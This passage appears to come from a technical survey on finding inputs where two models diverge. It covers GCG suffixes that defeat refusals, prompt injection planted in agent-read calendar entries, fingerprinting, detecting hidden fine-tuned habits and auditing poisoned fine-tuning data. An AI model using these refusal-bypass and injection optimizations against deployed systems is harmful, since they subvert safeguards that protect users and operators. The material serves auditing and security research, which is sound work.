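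Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that text optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, OpenAI's much stronger leading model of 2025. They placed the text in material that an AI agent would read, such as a calendar entry, and checked whether the agent carried out an inserted instruction, across 80 combinations of user task and inserted instruction. GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 was still vulnerable to a method that needs only the model's answers, which succeeded in about 5% of attempts when run on GPT-5 directly.

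Even a small modification to a model can stop transfer if it is designed to. *Snare* (2026) tested LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model, and found almost no transfer in either direction between the base models and the adapted ones. These adapters were a defence against optimized suffixes, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

### Inputs that identify a model

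Model identification requires an input that works on one model and on copies that others have modified, but not on unrelated models. A test can fail by matching an unrelated model or by missing a modified copy. In their survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a fingerprint, which uses properties that a model already has, from a watermark, which its developer adds.

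**TRAP.** Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), in *TRAP*, used GCG to find a suffix that makes one model answer a request for a random number with a chosen number. The loss is the cross-entropy of a full sentence:

$$L = -\log p\big(\text{“Sure, here is a random string of 4 digits: 4713”} \mid x\big)$$

They optimized 100 suffixes of 20 tokens for each of three models (Llama-2-7B, Guanaco-7B and Vicuna-7B) and collected ten answers per suffix. They tested the suffixes on ten models, including versions of GPT and Claude. Their false-alarm rate is the higher of the rate observed on other models and the rate expected by chance.

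| Length of number | Correct detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 digits | 96.0–100% | 0.10–0.83% |
| 4 digits | 95.2–100% | 0.01–0.20% |
| 5 digits | 75.5–96.0% | 0.001% |

The loss contains no second model, yet the suffixes hardly ever worked on other models. A likely reason is that the target was the answer 4713, which models have no shared tendency to give. By contrast, a suffix that weakens refusal in one safety-trained model may weaken it in another, because such models share a tendency to refuse. Gubri and colleagues also ran the search for 1,500 steps, three times as many as Zou and colleagues' standard setting, and a longer search fits the suffix more closely to one model.

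They also banned digits and hundreds of number-related words from the suffix. Otherwise the search could put the answer in the prompt, for example as "forty seven", and any model could copy it. Without this filter, the false alarm rate for Llama-2's four-digit suffixes rose from 0.13% to 3.82%. With only digits banned, it was 1.35%. Chen and colleagues' loss, which subtracts an unrelated model's probability, addresses the same problem without a list of banned words. Gubri and colleagues proposed a similar contrastive loss as future work.

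TRAP tests for one exact model, not for models derived from it. Its detection rate stayed at 81% or more at sampling temperatures below 1, but some system prompts (instructions an operator places before the user's message) made detection unreliable.

**LLMPrint.** Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, set out to recognize modified copies too. They asked a model for a random word and optimized a suffix to make it slightly prefer one token to another as its first word. If the two tokens have logits $z^+$ and $z^-$, with $d = z^+ - z^-$, the main part of the loss is

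$$-\log \sigma(d) + \alpha\,|d|, \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The first term favours the chosen token, and the second keeps the preference small. Setting the derivative to zero gives $d = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$ when $\alpha$ is below 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.25$, for instance, the chosen token ends up three times as probable as the other. A further term keeps all remaining tokens from outweighing the chosen one:

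$$\max\Big(0,\; \log \sum_{k \ne +,-} e^{z_k} - z^+\Big)$$

When a model only slightly prefers one token over another, the prompt is near the model's decision boundary. An unrelated model has its boundary elsewhere, so it may well prefer the other token. PrecisionDiff instead uses prompts near a boundary to make two copies of one model disagree. LLMPrint can tolerate a few such disagreements because it leaves a small margin and counts agreement over about 300 prompts.

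The method sets its detection threshold at the average agreement between models known to be unrelated, plus a chosen number of standard deviations. If unrelated models agreed on 55% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points (invented figures), a threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 70%.

Hu and colleagues tested five base models against 463 further-trained variants and 230 quantized ones. The ranges below cover the five base models.

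| What the tester can read | Change to the model | Descendants detected | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Further training | 90.3–96.7% | 0.6% |
| Token probabilities | Quantization | 87.5–95.7% | 0.5% |
| Text only | Further training | 86.7–96.1% | 1.5% |
| Text only | Quantization | 81.2–98.4% | 1.2% |

The descendants it missed had mostly lost a lot of general ability. For example, the Mistral-7B variants that it missed after further training scored about 20% lower than the original on standard benchmarks. Someone who knows the exact prompts and token pairs can also train the preferences away.

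In the same study, TRAP performed much worse than in its original tests. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, it detected 59.6% of further-trained descendants but also flagged 50.0% of unrelated models. Hu and colleagues explain that a fixed answer can easily change when someone modifies the model. That explains the missed descendants, but not why unrelated models gave a number they would rarely produce by chance. A different rule for turning answers into a verdict may be part of the reason, so the 50% figure is weak evidence against TRAP's original false-alarm rates.

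### Optimizing over a group of models

A search can widen transfer by using several models that should all respond, and narrow it by adding models that should not. Let $\ell_m(x)$ be the cross-entropy of the chosen answer under model $m$. If $M$ is the group that should give the answer and $N$ the group that should not, one possible loss is

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \ell_m(x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} \max\{0,\; \kappa - \ell_n(x)\}$$

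Using the first sum alone finds inputs that transfer to more models. The second sum pushes each model in $N$ away from the answer until its cross-entropy reaches $\kappa$, like the hinge loss used for the shared suffix on Qwen3-4B. An average can be low even when the input fails on one model. For example, losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 average only 0.73, although the third model is unlikely to give the answer. Replacing the first average with the largest loss makes the search focus on the model with the highest loss.

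*SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the first sum to make a fingerprint for Llama-2-7B that would also work on its descendants. It averaged over related models and several chat templates, and placed the 64 adjustable tokens in a table within the prompt to make the prompt look less unusual to automatic filters. The best group was Llama-2 and a pruned relative with 2.7 billion parameters, each run with two chat templates. The search used none of the other models in the table below.

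| Model tested | Success after search on Llama-2 alone | Success after search on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78% | 98% |
| Version trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 80% | 96% |
| Version trained with DPO, a method based on preferred answers | 34% | 82% |
| Vicuna | 14% | 56% |
| CodeLlama | 0% | 12% |
| Llama-2 with 5% pruned by the Taylor method | 14% | 72% |
| Llama-2 with 10% pruned by the Taylor method | 4% | 14% |
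| Eight unrelated model families, average | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Searching on the group made the fingerprint much more durable, but false alarms rose about tenfold, to 8% for the worst unrelated model. The loss had no second sum to penalize false alarms on unrelated models. The fingerprint also still failed on most queries to CodeLlama and to the more heavily pruned copy.

The choice of partner matters more than how close it is to the original. WizardMath has almost the same weights as Llama-2, but searching on both gave an average success rate below 10% on fine-tuned descendants. Searching on Llama-2 alone averaged about 9% on the six that Wang and colleagues tested, so a nearly identical partner seems to have added little. The pruned model, whose weights were much less similar, raised the average to about 22% even without the second template. A specialized partner can make the fingerprint too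 narrow. With a finance model in the group, success reached 94% on that model but only 4% on CodeLlama.

SRAF's control run paired Llama-2 with an unrelated model, EvoLLM. The input it produced almost never worked on other models, but it also worked on only 2% of queries to Llama-2 itself. Because the run failed to find a usable input, it isn't evidence about whether a usable one would work on other models.

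Optimizing an input on several models at once can also weaken its effect on each one. TRAP's four-digit suffixes had detection rates of 97% on Vicuna-7B and 100% on Guanaco-7B when the search used one model, but 84.8% and 81.8% when it used both. In Gupta and colleagues' image experiment, using one, three, five or seven classifiers made no clear difference to transfer, perhaps because pixel changes found with a single classifier already transferred well.

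### Testing on models, prompts and seeds that the search did not use

**Held-out models.** The tester should choose the held-out models before the search starts and hold out whole families, since a found input is more likely to work on a relative of an optimized model than on an unrelated one. The number of independent families limits how far the result generalizes. If none of eight randomly chosen families responds to the input, the share of all families that would respond could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Testing more prompts or more variants of the same eight families does not lower this limit. Hu and colleagues had hundreds of unrelated variants for each base model, but in the main tests these all descended from the four other base models.

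A test of whether a disagreement persists should instead use a held-out set of models derived from the original pair, and report results separately for each kind of change. SRAF's results for PPO and CodeLlama show how much an overall average would hide. The tester should also rerun the unmodified pair, so that a drop caused by a new chat template or sampling setting isn't mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

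**Held-out prompts.** The shared suffix on Qwen3-4B lost much of its effect on new requests, so a suffix's results on the prompts used in the search can greatly overstate how well it works on others. Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. Some requests were easy for many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. The thousand combinations of 20 requests and 50 suffixes therefore provide less independent evidence than a thousand separate trials, and the margin of error should allow for this.

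Retraining both models with new random seeds helps show whether a disagreement comes from the training recipes or from one training run. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ come from one recipe and $g_1$ and $g_2$ from another, each trained with a different seed. The tester searches for inputs using $f_1$ and $g_1$, then tries them on $f_2$ and $g_2$. If $f_2$ and $g_2$ disagree on these inputs far more often than either same-recipe pair does, the difference probably comes from the recipes. If $f_1$ and $g_1$ disagree but $f_2$ and $g_2$ do not, it probably comes from one training run. Training a large language model twice is rarely affordable, but repeating a fine-tuning run from the same base model with a new seed often is.

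## What a search costs and what could be run instead

A divergence search takes a fraction of a second on a pair of image classifiers but can take an hour on a pair of language models. Other methods sometimes need much less compute, so it is worth estimating the total compute for all the runs from all the seeds before starting.

### The cost of a campaign

The expected cost of finding disagreements from $N$ different seeds is

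$$C = \frac{N \times R \times T \times c}{s}$$

Each seed gets $R$ runs, a run takes $T$ steps on average, and each step uses compute $c$, so a seed uses $RTc$ on average. The success rate $s$ is the share of seeds on which at least one run finds a disagreement. Dividing $RTc$ by $s$ gives the average compute per successful seed, including the compute used on seeds that yield nothing. At a success rate of 50%, for example, finding 100 disagreements takes 200 seeds.

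The table applies the formula to two searches with one run per seed, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. The image search uses two classifiers the size of ResNet50 and settings like DIVA's. The token search runs GCG with 512 candidates on two language models with 7 billion parameters each. It assumes 100 tokens of text and two operations per parameter per token, and uses PrecisionDiff's average success rate for BF16 against FP16.

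| | Image search | Token search |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one forward pass | 8 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Cost of one step, in forward passes | 6 | 1,030 |
| Steps per run | 20 | 500 |
| Success rate | 95% | 84% |
| Operations per disagreement | 1 trillion | 860,000 trillion |
| Time on a GPU that does 200 trillion operations per second | 0.005 seconds | 72 minutes |

The token search takes about 850,000 times as much compute per disagreement as the image search. Each forward pass takes 175 times as much compute, each step needs 172 times as many passes, and a run has 25 times as many steps. The time estimate for the image search is optimistic, because such a small job leaves most of a GPU idle.

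PrecisionDiff's successful runs took 63 steps on average, so stopping each run at its first success would reduce $T$ from 500 to $0.84 \times 63 + 0.16 \times 500 = 133$, and the time to 19 minutes. The search would then also have to generate answers at every step to test for success. Stopping early would save much less on a control pair if runs on it almost always fail, because failed runs use all 500 steps, nearly four times the average for the pair of interest.

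$T$ also depends on how similar the models are, as DeepXplore's rising step counts for near-identical digit classifiers showed.

Restarting the search on a seed that has already succeeded wastes compute. If each run has a 30% chance of success, as in the earlier example, running every seed five times takes an average of 6.0 runs per disagreement. Stopping after the first success reduces this to 3.3, the same as running each seed once and using more seeds.

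### How later methods improve on GCG

In the token search above, scoring candidates takes 1,024 of the 1,030 forward passes per step and the gradients take the other six, so reducing the computation for gradients saves little. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a predicted gradient and leaves the scoring unchanged. Removing both backward passes would save 0.4% of the arithmetic with 512 candidates and about 11% with 16.

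Predicting gradients is also riskier with two models than with one. If the models nearly agree, the search relies on the small difference between their gradients, and the prediction errors could easily be larger than that difference.

Other methods reduce the computation needed for scoring. *Mask-GCG* (2025) learns which tokens in the suffix have little effect and removes them, so later passes process less text. It also describes probe sampling, an earlier method that uses a small draft model to speed up the choice of candidates. A draft model can help predict which candidates make a text more probable under one model, but it is less likely to predict which ones separate two nearly identical models, because it has no information about how they differ.

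A better choice of candidates can reduce the number of steps. GCG can rank a token highly just because its embedding is far away. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, put direction first. If $a$ is the gradient and $\Delta_v$ is the change in embedding for token $v$, they compute

$$C_v = \frac{-a \cdot \Delta_v}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_v \rVert}, \qquad S_v = -a \cdot \Delta_v$$

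GCG ranks tokens only by their predicted improvement $S_v$. The new rule first keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest cosine $C_v$, then samples among them with probabilities proportional to $e^{S_v/\gamma}$, so a smaller $\gamma$ favours tokens with larger $S_v$ more strongly.

Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction $(1, 0)$. A token that changes the embedding by $(3, 4)$ has $S_v = 3$, and one that changes it by $(2, 0.5)$ has $S_v = 2$, so GCG ranks the first token higher. But most of the first token's change is perpendicular to $(1, 0)$, where the gradient predicts no improvement. The new rule ranks the second token higher because its cosine is 0.97, compared with 0.60 for the first.

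This rule needs only a gradient, so it should work with a two-model loss. If the models have different embedding matrices, one can concatenate their gradients, concatenate the changes in embedding, and compute the cosine between the two results. Xu and colleagues tested the rule only on single models.

Their other improvement depends on a fixed target text. The loss rewards the start of a chosen answer and penalizes sample refusals that might follow it. Once the start of the model's answer is close to the target, the loss instead penalizes whatever unwanted continuation the model currently writes. A general divergence has no target text, so neither penalty applies.

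Xu and colleagues' comparison suggests that changes to the target may matter more than changes to the optimizer. In tests of overcoming Llama-2-7B's refusals, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests. Adding either momentum or probe sampling raised this to 56%. I-GCG reached 100%, but it uses more varied target texts, replaces several tokens per step, and starts from suffixes that worked on easier requests. The comparison does not show which of these changes mattered most. Xu and colleagues' own method also reached 100%, but the comparison does not fix the amount of compute, so it can't show which of the two methods is more efficient.

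*TROPT* (2026) uses a measure better suited to divergence searches. It runs 14 optimizers on the same 15 instructions, ranks them by the lowest loss each one reaches, and averages the ranks. The lowest loss does not depend on a judge and can be computed for any objective. However, an average rank does not show whether the winner led by a little or a lot. For a fair comparison on two models, each optimizer should get the same number of forward passes, because the same number of steps can require very different amounts of compute.

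| Change to GCG | Likely value with a two-model loss |
|---|---|
| Momentum | Works with any loss, and PrecisionDiff already uses it |
| Choosing candidates by direction first | Works with any loss that has a gradient |
| Replacing several tokens per step | Works with any loss |
| Removing tokens that have little effect | Works with any loss, but the saving is small if most of the text is fixed |
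| Scoring candidates on a draft model first | Doubtful if the two models nearly agree |
| Predicting the gradient | Small saving, and doubtful if the two models nearly agree |
| Changing the target text or penalizing refusals | Useful only with paired targets |

There is some evidence that optimizer changes work without a target text. Christian and colleagues modified GCG for their reward-score search using changes from Faster-GCG, a variant that accounts for the distance between tokens.

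### Searching without gradients

Matos Júnior and colleagues' random pixel search, DAEGEN, keeps a change if it raises the score

$$\Omega = |f(x') - g(x')| - c\,\lVert x' - x_0 \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards disagreement, and the second penalizes distance from the seed. DAEGEN needs only each model's top answer and its probability. The researchers gave it up to 50,000 queries per image and compared it with the three versions of DeepXplore.

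| Data and method | Success rate | Average distance from seed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepXplore with lighting changes | 73.2% | 14.0 | 5.6 s |
| Digits, DeepXplore with one rectangle | 83.1% | 5.0 | 6.5 s |
| Digits, DeepXplore with small dark squares | 62.4% | 1.0 | 7.3 s |
| Digits, DAEGEN | 100% | 6.7 | 0.4 s |
| Road images, DeepXplore with lighting changes | 36.6% | 90.1 | 11.0 s |
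| Road images, DeepXplore with one rectangle | 92.7% | 60.7 | 8.7 s |
| Road images, DeepXplore with small dark squares | 7.0% | 25.8 | 9.3 s |
| Road images, DAEGEN | 100% | 7.1 | 4.9 s |

These results don't show that random search is better than following gradients, because DeepXplore could make only realistic changes, while DAEGEN could set any pixel to any value. DeepXplore's search also aimed to activate new neurons. A fair test would allow both methods the same changes to the input and use the same loss.

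Matos Júnior and colleagues also compared DAEGEN on pairs of ImageNet classifiers with two black-box attacks, each with a budget of 10,000 queries. DAEGEN succeeded in 99.2% of cases, Simba in 73.1% and Tremba in 76.9%. Simba and Tremba attacked one classifier, and the researchers then checked whether another gave a different answer. As with PGD and DIVA, much of DAEGEN's advantage probably came from using both models in the search.

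DAEGEN averaged about 950 queries per image. DIVA's success rate on ResNet50 levelled off after 11 steps, which took about as much compute as 66 forward passes, although DIVA compared a different kind of network pair. The gap should widen as images get larger, because backpropagation gives the gradient for all 150,000 values of a colour photograph with the compute of a few forward passes, whereas nudging each value up and down would take 300,000 forward passes.

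Random search does much worse on tokens. In the PrecisionDiff comparison, random search and a genetic algorithm both failed almost every time. Gradient-free methods are more practical when the search varies few numbers, as in Reznik and colleagues' search over the 130 inputs of an image generator.

In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) sample sequences from a transformer once to estimate the range of patterns it has learned. They then search for prompts using only those samples, without running the transformer again, and can reuse the samples for any number of objectives. The method clearly beat GCG on some tasks and lost to it on others. They tested it on small transformers trained on artificial sequences whose underlying patterns have a simple known form, unlike those of ordinary language.

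### Ranking ordinary prompts by how much two models differ

Running both models on ordinary prompts and sorting the results by divergence takes much less compute than a gradient-based search. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* did this with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using the entropy-adjusted KL score described earlier. One version answered 1,000 prompts in at most 1,024 tokens each. At the highest-scoring positions, both versions then wrote 20 short continuations, and a language model compared them.

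Excluding those continuations, the two versions together processed at most about 2 million tokens, while one 500-step token search with the settings above processes about 51 million.

The differences were real but mostly in formatting. At one position, all 20 continuations from one version opened a formula with two dollar signs, while all 20 from the other used a single dollar sign.

The same study also compared whole answers, which revealed more. In one pair, a fine-tuned model gave harmful or risky advice, which showed up on only 3.4% of test prompts. But the study's methods missed another model's trained habit of assuming that the user is a woman, although the model did this when asked what to wear to a wedding. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the habit, and even on those, with 200 answers per prompt from each model, the fine-tuned and original models did not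 differ significantly.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for traces of fine-tuning in text that has nothing to do with the trained behaviour. They run a base model and its fine-tuned version on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then count how often each token appears in these lists:

$$\text{count}(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbf{1}\big[v \text{ is among the 100 largest values of } u^{\text{tuned}}_{n,t} - u^{\text{base}}_{n,t}\big]$$

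The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two models process 60,000 tokens in total, about 0.1% of the number they process in one token search.

Kocher and colleagues tested the method on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had trained to have 52 unusual habits and then to hide them. One habit was adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. "Chocolate" appeared at 12.5% of positions in the lists, compared with about 0.08% for a given token if the lists were random. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 habits.

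This works because many of the raised tokens are still far too improbable for the model to write. The L1 distance includes improbable tokens, which is a weakness in a search loss but here exposes traces that the model's answers would not show.

The method has two main limits. First, it returns words, not inputs on which the models behave differently, and "chocolate" alone does not reveal the habit. Kocher and colleagues matched the words to a known list of habits, which is easier than working out an unknown one. Second, the results depend on the choice of text. The model had a habit of using colour words in Spanish answers, but colours ranked highest only when the researchers used multilingual text. Similarly, a habit of writing probabilities as odds became visible when they used mathematics problems.

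Both kinds of ranking can miss behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. If a fraction $q$ of ordinary prompts reveal a difference, the chance that a sample of $n$ prompts includes at least one of them is $1-(1-q)^n$. With 1,000 prompts, that chance is 63% if one prompt in 1,000 reveals the difference, but 1% if one in 100,000 does.

On the figures above, ranking takes about 2,000 tokens per prompt, while a token search that stops at its first success takes about 16 million per disagreement. Ranking therefore uses fewer tokens when a difference appears in more than about one prompt in 8,000. For rarer differences, a search may use fewer, if it can find them. It may not find a secret password that changes a model's behaviour, for example, because there may be no useful gradient until most of the password is in place.

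The two methods also work together, because the prompts with the highest divergence make good seeds for a search.

### Proving that two networks stay close

Formal verification can prove an upper bound on divergence, which no search can do. Each query to the verifier halves the range that could contain the maximum, so narrowing that range from a width of 100 to 0.1 takes ten queries.

*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) compared verification with gradient attacks on 120 pairs of networks in each of several settings. PGD usually found the verified maximum disagreement on the traffic-control networks described earlier, but did much worse on two simpler control tasks.

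| Task | Inputs | Attack | Matched the verifier | Too low | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic, short training | 30 | PGD | 104 | 16 | 0 |
| Internet traffic, long training | 30 | One step | 111 | 9 | 0 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | PGD with output conditions | 56 | 61 | 3 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 2 | PGD with output conditions | 38 | 35 | 47 |

The networks with the fewest inputs gave the worst results, so a small input does not make a gradient search reliable. These tasks counted a difference only if both outputs met a condition, such as being at most zero. The search therefore had to maximize

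$$|f(x)-g(x)| - \lambda_1 \max\{0, f(x)\} - \lambda_2 \max\{0, g(x)\}$$

while adjusting the penalties $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Balancing the terms is harder than simply driving two outputs apart, and a language search that has to preserve the reference model's answer faces a similar problem.

The errors affected which networks Amir and colleagues kept when they tried to select ones that would cope with new conditions. For each task, they started with 16 networks that did well under the training conditions and removed those that disagreed most with the rest, on the theory that good networks behave alike while bad ones fail in different ways. With verified maxima, the method removed every network that failed in the new conditions. With gradient estimates, it kept at least one bad network on each of the two simpler tasks, under all three removal rules they tried, because an estimate that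 is too low makes a bad network appear to agree with the others.

Verification is slow even for small networks. In the longer version of the study, Amir and colleagues ran 24,000 queries on the traffic networks, each on a single processor. All but 12 finished within 12 hours, and those 12 timed out. On networks that had learned to add two of ten numbers, over 96% of 2,295 queries finished within an hour, but the longest took almost 14 hours.

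Verification quickly gets harder as networks grow. A ReLU, a common type of unit, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so it has two states. A network with $n$ such units has up to $2^n$ combinations of states, and joining two such networks squares that number. Verifiers can rule out most combinations without checking them one by one, but image classifiers with millions of weights and language models with billions are far larger than the networks tested here. A verifier that treats arithmetic as exact also cannot compare two copies of a model that differ only in rounding.

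### What an unsuccessful search means

The largest divergence a search finds, $D_{\text{found}}$, is only a lower bound on $D_{\max}$, the largest divergence that any permitted input produces. After an unsuccessful search, $D_{\max}$ could equal $D_{\text{found}}$ or be far higher. If a verifier also proves an upper bound, $D_{\max}$ lies between $D_{\text{found}}$ and that bound.

A report of an unsuccessful search should give $D_{\text{found}}$ along with the permitted set, the loss, the seeds and the budget. For example, "No disagreement found within 8/255 of 500 photographs, after 100 steps each" is useful, but it doesn't justify concluding that the two models agree.

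A test with a known difference makes the result more informative. One can fine-tune a copy of a model to answer a few unusual questions differently, then check how often the search finds the change with the same budget. Suppose it succeeds 70% of the time, and the chance that the real pair has a comparable difference was 50% beforehand. After one unsuccessful search, that chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5} \approx 23\%$$

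If a second search failed independently, the chance would fall to about 8%. In practice, repeated searches often fail for the same reason, such as a vanishing gradient, so another failure with the same method would lower the chance by less. Changing the loss or the starting point gives a more independent check. The planted difference may also be easier to find than a natural one, which would make the 70% too high.

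### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method to try first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two image classifiers with available weights | Joint gradient search | Gives only a lower bound |
| Two image classifiers that return only answers and probabilities | Random or evolutionary search using both models | Needs many more queries as images get larger |
| Two language models that may differ on ordinary prompts | Rank prompts by divergence and compare whole answers | Misses rare triggers, and formatting can dominate the ranking |
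| A base model and a fine-tuned copy with an unknown change | *Diff Mining* on several kinds of text | Returns words that someone must interpret |
| Two language models and a specific, rare difference to look for | Token search with paired targets | Costs minutes to hours of GPU time per disagreement |
| Two language models with no idea how they differ | Rank prompts, then start a token search from the highest scores | Little evidence on how well a general divergence works as a loss |
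| Two small networks that must never differ by more than a set amount | Gradient search for a counterexample, then verification | Verification can run out of time even on small networks |

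## What a found disagreement shows

A found disagreement proves that two models differ on one input. By itself it proves little more, because a search can find such an input for almost any pair of deep networks.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train classifiers in pairs. The second classifier is trained to agree with the first on the training data and disagree with it on other inputs, so that it has to rely on different features. In a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, they made the other inputs with PGD, moving each training point a short distance to where the classifiers agreed least. They explain in an appendix that this fails for deep networks with high-dimensional inputs, because it is usually "easy to find a bounded perturbation" on which the two classifiers disagree. If the classifiers already disagree after a tiny change to an input, training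 them to disagree there doesn't make the second one rely on different features.

The remark is about training data, but it applies equally to audits. On more than 90% of photographs, DIVA made a quantized classifier fail while the original stayed correct. PrecisionDiff made two copies of the same language model disagree on 84% of requests, although the copies differed only in rounding.

Two models can even disagree completely without either having a defect. Pagliardini and colleagues analyse a simple case in which every input has two features, say colour and shape, and both always match the label in the training data. A classifier that uses only colour is perfect on this data, and so is one that uses only shape, so it is impossible to tell from the training data which feature matters. The two classifiers give opposite answers on any input where colour and shape indicate different labels.

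### Comparing the suspect pair with control pairs

A more useful question is whether the suspect pair disagrees more than pairs of models whose differences are known to be harmless. A test could run as follows:

1. Fix the loss, the permitted set, the seed inputs, the number of restarts, the budget and the measure for the final comparison.
2. Train control pairs on the same data with the same settings, so that the two models in each pair differ only in their training seed.
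3. Run the same search on every control pair and on the suspect pair, and record the largest divergence it reaches from each seed input.
4. Compare the whole distribution of these maxima, since the single largest value depends on one lucky run.
5. Repeat the comparison with new training seeds and new seed inputs.
6. Shorten each found input to the part that causes the disagreement.
7. Look for the same behaviour on natural inputs.

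If the search finds a disagreement between the models in a control pair from 99% of seed inputs, a suspect pair can hardly score higher, even if its models differ more. A smaller perturbation bound or a smaller search budget solves this. One option is to adjust them on a few spare control pairs until the search succeeds from about half of the seed inputs.

Control pairs also have to match the suspect pair in every harmless respect. Suppose an auditor compares a suspect fine-tuned model with its base model. Almost any fine-tuning would make the two disagree more than a change of seed would, so controls that differ only in seed would make harmless fine-tuning look suspicious. A fairer control compares the base model with a copy fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data.

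### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor suspects that someone slipped unwanted examples into a language model's fine-tuning data. The auditor fine-tunes 41 copies of the base model on a clean version of the data. Forty of these copies form 20 control pairs, and the last forms the suspect pair with the suspect model. For each pair, the search starts from the same 100 questions and maximizes the JS divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69.

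| Measure over 100 searches | Lowest control pair | Middle of the controls | Highest control pair | Suspect pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest divergence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Median divergence | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Share of searches above 0.5 | 6% | 11% | 18% | 41% |

A divergence of 0.68 is close to the maximum and would look alarming without the controls. But suppose three control pairs reach 0.68 or more. If the suspect model were just another clean copy, its pair would be equally likely to take any rank among the 21. The chance of a rank at least this high is

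$$\frac{1 + b}{1 + n}$$

where $n$ is the number of control pairs and $b$ is the number that match or beat the suspect pair. For the largest divergence this gives 4/21, or 19%, which is weak evidence. For the median no control pair comes close, so the chance is 1/21, or 4.8%.

With 20 control pairs, the result can't go below 4.8%, however far the suspect pair stands out. Reaching 1% takes 99 control pairs. The auditor should also choose the measure in advance, because with three independent measures a clean pair would have about a 14% chance of coming top on at least one. The three measures in the table are related, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 4.8%.

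The 2,100 full searches in this test would take about 2,100 GPU-hours, based on the earlier estimates for language models with 7 billion parameters, on top of the 41 fine-tuning runs. The auditor could reduce the amount of training by making only 19 clean copies and comparing all 20 models, including the suspect, with one another. Each model's score is then its average divergence from the other 19, and a clean model in the suspect's place would have the highest score one time in 20. There are 190 pairs of models, so using about 11 questions per pair would keep the number of searches about the same.

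If the auditor also has the suspect data, they can test whether the result replicates by fine-tuning a second model on it with a new seed. With fresh control pairs each time, the suspect pair would rank first of 21 in both runs by chance about once in 441 tries. Without that data, the auditor can only search the same suspect model again, which helps confirm that the model is unusual but doesn't show whether its data or its training seed is the cause.

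The auditor also needs to explain the excess, which could come from something as minor as a preference for bullet points. Suppose the auditor shortens the 41 inputs with a divergence above 0.5, and 28 of them still contain the name of one rail company. The auditor then asks all the models 500 ordinary travel questions. The suspect model recommends that company in 22% of its answers, and the clean copies do so in 3 to 6% of theirs. The auditor can now describe and measure the behaviour without any optimized input. If the shortened inputs had nothing in common and the models behaved alike on ordinary questions, the excess would still be real but would matter little in practice.

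### Why the base model needs its own search

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, ran the same gradient search on a base model and on fine-tuned versions of it. They fine-tuned three open models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, on answers that combined a wanted trait (historical background) with an unwanted one (reckless advice about extreme sports or finance). During training, they put a label in the prompt for the reckless answers, so that the models would link recklessness to the label and be less reckless without it. One method, SIP+, used an English sentence as the label, and the other, NIP, used a new token that no user can type.

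They then used GCG to look for a typed prompt that would bring the reckless advice back. The search adjusted a 20-token system prompt for 250 steps, with 64 candidates per step, to maximize the log-probability of the opening of a reckless answer minus that of a safe rewrite. It compared two answers from one model, so it is not a divergence search, but the problem of interpretation is the same.

Africa and Holmes ran the search separately against the base model, the SIP+ version and the NIP version, then tested each version under all three prompts. The table gives the highest result for the base model and the NIP version. A language model judged how dangerous each answer was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether a reader might believe it.

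| Model and topic | Mean danger, base | Mean danger, NIP | Believable dangerous answers, base | Believable dangerous answers, NIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sports | 0.74 | 0.13 | 15.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, sports | 0.94 | 0.75 | 4.5% | 70.5% |
| OLMo, sports | 0.94 | 0.98 | 15.5% | 41.5% |
| Qwen, finance | 0.23 | 0.11 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemma, finance | 0.95 | 0.73 | 11.0% | 52.5% |
| OLMo, finance | 0.88 | 0.93 | 8.0% | 24.5% |

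The base model had a danger score of 0.94 on sports, although nobody had trained it to be reckless, so Gemma's score of 0.75 does not show that a hidden trait had returned. All 18 prompts in the experiment contained a request for wrong or misleading advice among their unreadable tokens, and an ordinary model may simply follow such a request.

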